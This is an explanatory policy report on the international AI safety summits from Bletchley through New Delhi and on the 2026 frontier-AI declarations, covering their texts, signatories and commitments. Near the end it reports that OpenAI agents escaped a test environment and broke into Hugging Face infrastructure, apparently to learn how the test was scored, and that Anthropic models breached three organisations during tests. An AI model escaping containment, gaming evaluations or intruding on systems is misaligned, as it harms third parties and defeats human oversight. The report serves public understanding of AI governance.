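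Sunak also objected that only the developers were testing their models for safety. He did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework", particularly as only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He called a complete loss of control of AI one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and told the public not to lose sleep over it. He still argued for acting, because the outcome would be so bad and because developers themselves had warned about it. That argument will not persuade anyone who thinks governments should focus mainly on likely harms.

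The focus on frontier AI also suited Sunak's domestic policy. In the same speech he said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. If the main problem is ignorance about future models, research and testing are the natural response. A focus on harm from systems already in use would have made legislation harder to put off.

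### The civil society letter and the government's reply

More than 100 organisations and individuals objected in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October 2023. The campaign group Connected by Data organised it with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Other signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*).

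The critics thought the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks while millions of people were already suffering harm. Their examples included workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers unfairly profiled by postcode, and people living under biometric surveillance or predictive policing. They also objected to the guest list, writing that the companies that built frontier systems were helping to shape the rules while the workers and communities most affected had been marginalised. They wanted those groups to have an equal say, and argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

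Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, spoke the same day at the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the summit. She did not mention the letter but addressed its main complaint. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, she accepted that some risks were "causing harm today" and said that others were uncertain. She considered doing nothing the greatest risk. She noted that the government's Frontier AI Taskforce had recruited the researcher Rumman Chowdhury to lead its work on AI's effects on society, and said that the Fringe helped the wider public to be heard.

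The government could also point to its *AI Safety Summit* programme (2023), in which one of the four opening roundtables covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Clifford told MPs afterwards that he regarded bias as a safety risk and rejected the division between short-term and long-term dangers. Before the summit, the government supported four official events with outside organisations, including the Royal Society and the British Academy, so that more people could contribute.

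These replies address only part of the letter. The roundtable was about the effects of frontier AI on society, but programs that score loan applicants or select workers for dismissal usually aren't frontier AI. The government had left such systems to domestic policy, which Sunak had promised not to rush. Being consulted before the meeting also did not entitle people to attend it. The host wanted a "small and focused discussion" of around 100 participants, and about 150 came, some of them from civil society.

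The letter was less convincing when it suggested that work on present harms would prepare governments for future ones. Some of it would, since officials who can audit a hiring system have learned something about auditing AI. But a rule against biased lending doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. That takes specialist tests, which companies and governments had barely begun to develop. The two sides disagreed mostly about priorities, as the participants at Bletchley did. The chair's summary records "a range of views" on which risks should come first, and many participants wanted to address both at once.

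Outside opinion was mixed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the summit had pushed long-term risks to the forefront and caused some controversy, but judged it a substantive contribution to global AI governance (*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*).

### Why Britain invited China, and which sessions it attended

Sunak expected criticism for inviting China. In his speech of 26 October, he defended the decision by saying that no AI strategy could be serious "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". An expert comment in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, gave a practical reason for including China. If Western developers stopped their models from giving out dangerous biological information but Chinese developers did not, anyone who wanted it could use a Chinese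 system.

China took part in all of the first day, including the Declaration. On the second day, two meetings ran in parallel. Donelan chaired one for ministers from all the countries, including China. They agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, later co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. Sunak chaired the other for a smaller group of "like-minded" governments and the leading companies, and China was not invited.

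That smaller meeting produced a separate text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries and the EU supported it: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. So did Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. Governments planned to build up their own testing ability and to share results when it was safe.

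In the text, governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, but no clause obliges a company to hand over a model by a certain date or to delay a release if the results are bad. Sunak (2023) described it more strongly in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, calling it a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release.

Press reports suggested that China had refused to sign up to testing. Clifford told MPs that there had been no disagreement and that the organisers had always meant this session for like-minded countries. He said that Chinese AI companies served only customers in China, where Western companies had none, so the two groups of governments were dealing with different companies. He added that the testing was intrusive and would be easier among countries with shared values and a long history of security cooperation. Aaron Bell, a member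 of the committee, pointed out that the commercial separation could change. The security argument would still apply if it did, and Clifford thought it unlikely that China would ever join the same testing regime, though he hoped that standards might become more alike.

### The leaders' texts at Seoul

The leaders' session of the Seoul summit took place by video on 21 May 2024. The participants were the EU and the ten countries that had joined it in backing the testing statement at Bletchley. They adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) and an annex on safety science. The UK government published the declaration.

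The Seoul Declaration lists safety as one of three "inter-related goals", with innovation and inclusivity. The leaders wanted AI to help with the world's greatest challenges, narrow digital divides, respect cultural and gender diversity, and do less damage to the environment. They also wanted to protect "democratic values", a phrase missing from the Bletchley Declaration and one that China might have found harder to accept. They supported creating AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks, and encouraged the institutes to cooperate.

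The Seoul Declaration mentions frontier AI in only one sentence, where the leaders recognise the "particular responsibility" of the organisations that develop and deploy it. The declaration does not mention catastrophic or severe harm, weapons or loss of control. Someone who read only this text would reasonably group it with the broad-principles declarations, although most of its signatories were rich democracies that had agreed on frontier testing six months earlier.

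The annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is narrower. The leaders declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network to speed up AI safety research. Possible steps included sharing information about what models can do, monitoring incidents, exchanging tests and data, and creating shared technical resources. Comparable tests would be useful because two institutes could otherwise disagree about the same model simply by measuring different things. Signatories "may" take these steps but are not required to, and the text has no budget or timetable.

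### The Ministerial Statement and its thresholds

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the most specific text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It also follows the three aims, with seven paragraphs on innovation and inclusivity and six on safety. Among other things, ministers promised to make AI resources easier for small firms and researchers to obtain, and encouraged companies to use low-power chips.

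The safety paragraphs describe two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups, to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Or a model might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. This is far more concrete than the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control". Ministers referred to a model's "propensity" to evade oversight as well as its capability. A model may be able to deceive its operators but rarely do so, and a test of capability alone would not show how often it happens.

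Ministers did not name cyberattacks or disinformation among the severe risks, although cybersecurity had been one of the two main concerns at Bletchley. Their list is not exhaustive, since they wrote only that severe risks "could" come from the abilities they described.

The most important promise was a plan to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". For example, a model that, with its safeguards switched off, could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent might be over the threshold even if the version on sale refused every such request. Its developer could still argue for releasing it, but would have to show that the safeguards were good enough. Crossing such a threshold therefore calls for extra precautions but does not by itself rule out release.

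Ministers put off setting the thresholds and did not say what governments would do once a model crossed one. They stated an "ambition" to develop proposals with companies, researchers and civil society "for consideration" before the next summit, in France. A government could meet that commitment by discussing a draft and rejecting it. The statement from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contains no thresholds.

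All the Bletchley signatories except Brazil, China and Ireland also signed the Ministerial Statement, though Ireland was still represented indirectly through the EU. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

| Governments | Bletchley Declaration | Bletchley testing statement | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
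| Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Netherlands, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Brazil, China, Ireland | Yes | No | No | No |
| New Zealand | Joined October 2024 | No | No | Yes |
| Mexico | No | No | No | Yes |

According to the UK government press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person in Seoul, and China joined the discussions on AI safety on 22 May. China therefore helped to discuss the Ministerial Statement but did not sign it. The British government gave no reason in the press release. Clifford's explanation for the 2023 testing session does not fit well here, because the signatories included countries outside the small like-minded group, such as Saudi Arabia and Rwanda.

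Attendance is not a reliable guide to who signed. A news agency report carried by the Philippine News Agency, *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*, counted representatives of only 19 countries at the summit, so some of the 27 governments apparently supported the statement without attending.

### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out on 21 May, the same day as the leaders' texts, but they are not an agreement between states. Companies made the commitments, and the announcement came on behalf of the British and South Korean governments, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents. In the Seoul Declaration the leaders only "note" the commitments, as the G20 had done in 2019 with the OECD's recommendations to governments.

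Sixteen companies from regions including the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe initially signed the commitments. The Chinese government itself signed nothing in Seoul. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, if they had not already done so, explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. Each framework centres on risk thresholds that the company defines in advance. The company must say how it will keep risks below these thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting unreleased weights from theft. It must also have a process for responding if a model reaches a threshold, and may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges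 that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes the strictest clause. "In the extreme", companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. The companies also promised to keep investing in their ability to assess risks, set thresholds and check whether safeguards work, according to the copy of the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*.

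The companies accepted a condition under which they would have to stop, but no government promised anything so definite at Bletchley or Seoul. Ministers agreed only to work on proposals for thresholds. Donelan described these as parallel tasks, in which companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on defining where risks become severe. If governments had finished their part, outsiders could have compared each company's thresholds with a common standard.

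Without such a standard, the clause's strictness depends on the company applying it, which writes the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. A company that set its thresholds very high could release almost anything without breaking its commitment. A published framework at least allows others to spot this. METR found that three developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had already made detailed public commitments containing the main elements.

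The commitments were also voluntary. For *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether that was enough, given reports that three of four developers had not yet provided the pre-release testing access they had agreed to at Bletchley. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and called the commitments "a historic first".

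## Why did the summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 adopt broader texts?

The French and Indian governments widened the agenda because they wanted more countries to benefit from AI and to have a say in how the world governs it. The declarations from their summits, in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, cover access, jobs, energy and skills, and neither mentions frontier AI. The United States and Britain had signed the Bletchley Declaration but refused to sign the Paris text. A year later both endorsed the New Delhi text, although it contains even less about safety.

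### The Paris priorities

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI is six paragraphs long. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, the participants set themselves six main priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding concentrated markets
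- encouraging uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet"
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

Three projects began to put these priorities into practice. Nine countries founded a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support shared data, models, computing power, audits and training. A footnote in the copy from the French presidency's press service lists them as Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The participants also discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at one of these summits, and welcomed an observatory on the subject at the International Energy Agency. The agency's head announced that it would open on 10 April, according to Climate Action. The third project was a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Outsiders can easily check whether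 these bodies exist, but not whether most of the Bletchley promises were kept. However, two of the three bodies only gather information.

On governance, the signatories called for "global reflection" on a list of questions that starts with safety and continues with sustainable development, innovation, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. They also reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly set up six months later.

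The Paris statement met some of the demands of the unions and campaigners who had criticised the Bletchley summit. It listed work as a separate priority and mentioned working conditions and "social dialogue", meaning talks between employers, workers and governments. But it did not mention dismissal by algorithm, biometric surveillance or predictive policing, which had been the campaigners' main examples of present harm.

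### What the Paris signatories wrote about safety

The Paris statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The signatories wrote that harnessing AI's benefits for economies and societies depends on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see, and to continue working on transparency.

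That last promise is the only place the statement uses the word "risks". Governments kept disinformation from the list of dangers they had named at Bletchley, but dropped cybersecurity and biotechnology. The statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, tests of models before release or the AI safety institutes that leaders had supported in Seoul. The governments also did not return to the Seoul plan for thresholds. The meetings they listed as next steps included a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum on ethics, but none specifically on frontier safety.

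*Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the Paris text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. That description is generous, because the signatories added nothing to their earlier promises. They did praise the earlier work and cancelled none of it, so a government that had signed all three texts could regard its old promises as still in force.

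The omissions were already in the text four days before the American vice president's speech to the summit on 11 February, which many people associate with the turn away from safety. EU governments had finished voting to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), and the draft that the Council circulated the next day has exactly the same paragraph on safety as the final text. The omissions were therefore not a last-minute concession to anyone, though the hosts may have kept the paragraph short in the hope of winning American support.

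One sentence on governance changed after 7 February. In the draft, participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, they only take note of discussions in other forums. The mapping came from a group that had met for seven months before the summit, so someone presumably objected to endorsing its results.

### How many governments signed in Paris

The Canadian list, carried by the Canadian press-release service CNW (2025) on 12 February 2025, has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French presidency's list from the previous day also has 58 numbered countries, but it includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, so it names only 57. It also includes 15 organisations, among them UNESCO, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the European consumer organisation BEUC.

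Other totals are higher. Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the two unions on 13 February, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave a total of 64. A few governments may have signed late. Some reports also confused countries with blocs. The Law Gazette reported 60 national signatories and then added the EU and the African Union, but the Canadian total of 60 already includes both unions.

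All 27 EU members signed individually and make up nearly half of the 58. China, India, Brazil, Japan and South Africa are also on the list. According to the Canadian list, 22 of the 28 countries that originally signed at Bletchley also signed in Paris. The six that did not were the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

### Britain's reasons for refusing

The British government said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. Twycross (2025), a culture minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords who had asked about the refusal. She wrote that Britain had agreed with much of the text and had signed agreements on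 sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris.

The complaint about security fits the text, which never mentions national security and omits cyberattacks and biology, the two fields in which the Bletchley Declaration came closest to the subject. The complaint about governance is also fair, since the statement doesn't specify which body should do what. But the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of a summit hosted by a previous British government, was hardly clearer on that point.

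Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. He had a point, because both official complaints are about what the statement left out. A government can reasonably decline to sign a text it finds inadequate, but refusing a non-binding statement for being too weak is unusual, because signing has few drawbacks and doesn't prevent a government from wanting more. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal would damage the country's standing on AI.

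Some observers suspected that Britain was following the United States. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentioned reports that Britain would not sign after the Americans had raised concerns about the wording. Downing Street denied this, and a spokesperson said, "This isn't about the US," according to BusinessCloud. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) quoted a slightly different official explanation, that the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security". "Opportunity" suggests that ministers also wanted a text friendlier to growth, but that word does not feature in Twycross's letter.

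### What is known about the American refusal

The United States did not immediately explain its decision, according to Reuters, and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to do so. Any account of its motives is therefore inferred, mostly from Vice President JD Vance's remarks to the summit on 11 February.

In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He argued that American AI should remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers. He wanted international rules that would foster the technology rather than strangle it. In the Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he also said that nobody would win the AI future "by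 hand-wringing about safety".

It is tempting to conclude that the United States refused because the statement was about safety. But the statement was hardly about safety, and an administration that wanted to change the subject could have welcomed it for that reason. Other parts of the speech conflict more directly with the text:

- Vance objected to European rules on "so-called misinformation", whereas the signatories promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity.
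- He complained that friendly countries were driving reliable power off their grids. The signatories wanted AI that used less energy.
- He was troubled that foreign governments might tighten the rules on American technology companies. The signatories wanted more coordination of governance, partly through the UN.

The Independent reported that the Americans disliked the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which would also fit the administration's politics, but nobody confirmed the report. China's signature is a weaker explanation. Vance did warn that taking cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW, but the same administration signed the New Delhi text a year later, as did China.

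Britain and the United States seem to have refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. Britain said publicly that it wanted more on security and governance, while Vance's speech implies that the Americans wanted less governance. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* also calls their reasons "very different".

### The New Delhi Declaration and its seven pillars

India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven thematic parts, which the hosts called chakras, or pillars. Each is only a paragraph or two long and comes with at least one voluntary initiative.

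| Pillar | What the signatories wanted | Voluntary initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable connectivity and access to AI for all countries | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption, with open-source applications "where appropriate" | Global AI Impact Commons, to help regions copy successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, industry-led measures and suitable policies | Trusted AI Commons, a shared set of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note |
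| Science | Fewer barriers to research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Better access to knowledge, services and opportunities | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Human capital | Skills, AI literacy and training for workers and officials | Guiding principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Affordable systems that use less energy | Guiding principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook |

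The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in this short text. The signatories only "take note" of most of the initiatives. They "recognize" the Trusted AI Commons and the principles on efficient AI, which is slightly more supportive. They promised no money or computing power and set no deadlines, so a government could endorse the whole declaration without taking part in any of the initiatives.

### The passage on secure and trusted AI

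The signatories call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational" to building trust and getting the most benefit from the technology. They say it "remains important" to better understand the "potential security aspects". They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that allow innovation while promoting the public interest.

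"Security in AI systems" usually means protecting a system from theft, tampering or attack. It can also cover the danger that people will use the system against others, but the signatories did not define the term. A bank that protects its chatbot from hackers and a laboratory that tests whether its model can design a pathogen could both claim to follow this passage. The phrase "potential security aspects" is also weaker than the warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" that 26 of these governments signed in 2023.

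The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm", "human rights", "fairness", "privacy" or "transparency". This is unusual among the broad declarations. The OECD and UNESCO texts put rights at the centre, and the Paris statement at least mentions them. The New Delhi Declaration covers many subjects but is mainly about spreading and using AI. People who thought the Bletchley Declaration neglected discrimination or surveillance would find even less about either in this one.

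The New Delhi declaration's passage on secure and trusted AI was settled before the leaders arrived. It appears word for word in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated within the EU on 10 February. That draft was already a revision, so governments may have removed stronger language earlier.

Two voluntary commitments made in New Delhi, separate from the declaration, covered frontier AI. Under the second, organisations and governments are to develop data and benchmarks for testing how well AI works in under-represented languages and cultures, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. This commitment concerns the most capable models, but it aims to make them useful to more people. It might also help with safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request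 in English may comply with it in another language.

### From 88 endorsements to 91

India's state broadcaster reported 88 endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February 2026, in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. The organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

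The first 88 endorsers of the New Delhi text included the United States, China and Britain, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. A text that governments so hostile to one another can all endorse is unlikely to commit them to much. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the countries the hosts most wanted to reach, are missing from the list, though both had signed in Paris.

The American endorsement is easier to understand than the refusal in Paris. On 20 February, before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the delegation, said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. The declaration does not contain the words "governance", "inclusive" or "sustainable". Its signatories also promise to respect national sovereignty, and the White House's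 *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative to global governance. By this the administration meant, in part, countries building their own systems with American technology. The declaration favoured wide adoption of AI, which suited a government that wanted to sell that technology abroad.

Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with the reasons it gave for not signing in Paris. The New Delhi text has less on governance than the Paris one and does not mention national security. Either the government had changed its mind about what such texts are for, or it had not given all its reasons in 2025. It may also have wanted to stay on good terms with India, or to avoid refusing twice, particularly once the Americans were willing to sign.

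### The hosts' reasons for widening the agenda

France set out three aims before its summit, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025): to give many users access to independent, safe and reliable AI, to make AI less damaging to the environment, and to make global governance effective and inclusive. The programme had five themes: AI in public service, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Trust was the theme closest to safety, which had been the purpose of the Bletchley meeting.

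The preparations also involved a much wider range of participants. More than 800 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups took part in contact groups from the summer of 2024. A separate working group on governance brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described its approach as a "broad lens" that took in technical standards, ethics guidelines and safety frameworks. Having so many participants probably made a broad agenda hard to avoid, since each group had its own concerns and few of them built or tested frontier models.

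President Emmanuel Macron's argument was mainly about dependence. He rejected "any subjugation" and called for "just and open access to these innovations for the entire planet", according to Anadolu Agency's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* (2025) likewise said that AI should serve everyone and "preserve our sovereignty". This was a natural position for a country that had hundreds of AI start-ups and wanted to rely less on American and Chinese systems.

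France also had a commercial motive, though this does not make the official reasons insincere. Investors are more likely to attend a summit about opportunity than one about catastrophe. CSIS judged that France's approach made consensus much harder to reach but helped it attract investment in French AI, and the French government announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

In the official magazine New India Samachar (2026), the Indian government summed up its aim as "AI for All", based on equity, access and global cooperation. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) adds affordability and notes that the outcome closely matched what India had planned to seek. The declaration opens with a Sanskrit phrase meaning welfare and happiness for all, and its signatories state that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. On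 this view, the main danger is being left out, because a country without data centres, trained engineers or models that work in its languages would have to buy whatever others choose to sell.

India also wanted to change who led the discussion. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a London-based policy organisation, told NBC News that it was good for the world not to see AI as just a race between America and China, and that India was the country rejecting that view most confidently (*India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*). China was less prominent than it had been in Paris, though it still called for closer cooperation on governance, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, an American AI policy research organisation.

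### Did the summits push safety aside?

Critics called the Paris statement a step back. Dillet (2025), in *As US and UK refuse to sign the Paris AI Action Summit*, described it as less ambitious than the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and Britain's complaint about national security was a milder version of the same criticism. The texts support this criticism. In fifteen months, governments went from promising to act together on catastrophic harm to a single paragraph that doesn't mention it, and a year later to a declaration without the word "safety". The American delegation welcomed the change. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, credited Vance with trying to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

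The timing made the change more worrying to people who fear frontier AI. Models were becoming more capable each year, and ministers in Seoul had left the work on thresholds unfinished. No other intergovernmental meeting was ready to take up that work if the summits did not. The UN's Dialogue did not yet exist when leaders met in Paris, and its organisers later chose not to make frontier risk a separate topic.

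The summits adopted broader texts because most countries need something from AI other than protection from frontier risks. The UN Secretary-General warned in a speech against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", in which a few companies and countries race ahead and most developing nations get nothing. Very few governments have a company on their territory that could build a frontier model. The rest could do little about such a model, but they can train teachers, improve internet connections and negotiate for computing power. When the UN consulted on its 2026 Dialogue, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first.

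Access also helps somewhat with safety. A government without experts or computing power cannot check what a company tells it about a model, and it will struggle to respond when an AI-assisted attack shuts down its hospitals. The audits supported by the Paris platform and the shared benchmarks in the Trusted AI Commons could help if they are funded and used.

But the reply explains only why governments added access and development to the agenda, not why they had to remove frontier risk. The ministers in Seoul had covered both sets of issues in one text, which Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia all signed. Poorer countries also have reasons to care about grave risks, since a pandemic or a large cyberattack would reach them too and they have less to spend on recovery.

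American opposition explains the New Delhi text better than the Paris one. The United States might well have refused to sign a New Delhi text that included Seoul's thresholds. In Paris it declined to sign anyway, so the hosts could have kept a stronger paragraph on safety and lost little. France returned to the subject in a separate text, the Paris Call of November 2026.

The reply also depends on the broader declarations delivering access. Nine founders did create the Paris platform. In New Delhi, governments agreed that affordable AI resources were critical for every country, but the charter they took note of does not require anyone to provide them.

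## What did governments agree on frontier AI in September and November 2026?

Governments issued two joint texts on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. By 10 November, nine countries and several companies that build frontier models had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither text is legally binding, and the United States and China joined neither. The United States instead signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners and negotiated with China over how the two countries would warn each other of AI incidents.

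### The Évian meeting and the incidents of the summer

On 17 June 2026, the G7 leaders held a working lunch in Évian, France, with more than a dozen AI executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Five days earlier, Anthropic had taken its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with an American directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the directive "strictly nationalist". He wanted the democracies to share such models and regulate them together. Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards and analyse risks impartially.

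The leaders were therefore arguing about access as well as safety. The two are connected because a government that cannot use a model will also find it hard to test.

The Call for Control refers to AI systems that broke into real computer systems, without naming the cases. The leaders who endorsed it almost certainly had the Hugging Face attack of July in mind. Ramos's *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic disclosed at the end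 of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

All of these breaches happened during tests, which complicates the usual remedy of testing models more thoroughly before release. Testing what a model can do to other people's computers is dangerous if the model can escape the test environment.

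### What the Call for Control asks for

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control, which is barely a page long. Its endorsers declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that people must develop and use it in line with international law. They also make three requests.

They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks". Access matters because an outsider who can only type questions into the finished product learns much less than one who can also examine the model with its safeguards switched off. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, since a company can't impose rules on its competitors.

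Governments and regional organisations are to coordinate common standards and become more transparent, partly by sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust. Such capacity-building is a standard aim of the broad-principles texts, but here the leaders apply it to the safety of frontier models. A health ministry in Nairobi, for example, could then get an independent opinion on a model's dangers without relying on its developer.

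The most ambitious request is to the UN's member states, who should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would have three tasks:

- **Setting standards.** Common test methods would be an obvious place to start.
- **Enabling verification.** Someone other than the developer would be able to check whether a claim about a model, or about the precautions around it, is true.
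- **Convening states when a model crosses a capability threshold.** Governments would meet to discuss what to do about it.

The third task is new, because ministers in Seoul had left open what governments would do once a model crossed a threshold. But the Call did not propose letting the institution delay a release or order a developer to stop, and it did not specify any thresholds. The Hindustan Times pointed out that governments would still have to negotiate such details.

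An institution of this kind would also need to find out quickly when a model had crossed a threshold. The developer usually knows first, and most leading developers are American or Chinese. Without the cooperation of those two governments, the institution might learn about a dangerous model at the same time as the public.

### Who endorsed it, and whether France did

The list from the Finnish president's office contains 11 European countries (Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain) and nine others (Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates). Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates joined through their foreign ministers, and the other 17 through their presidents or heads of government. Ten of the 20 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

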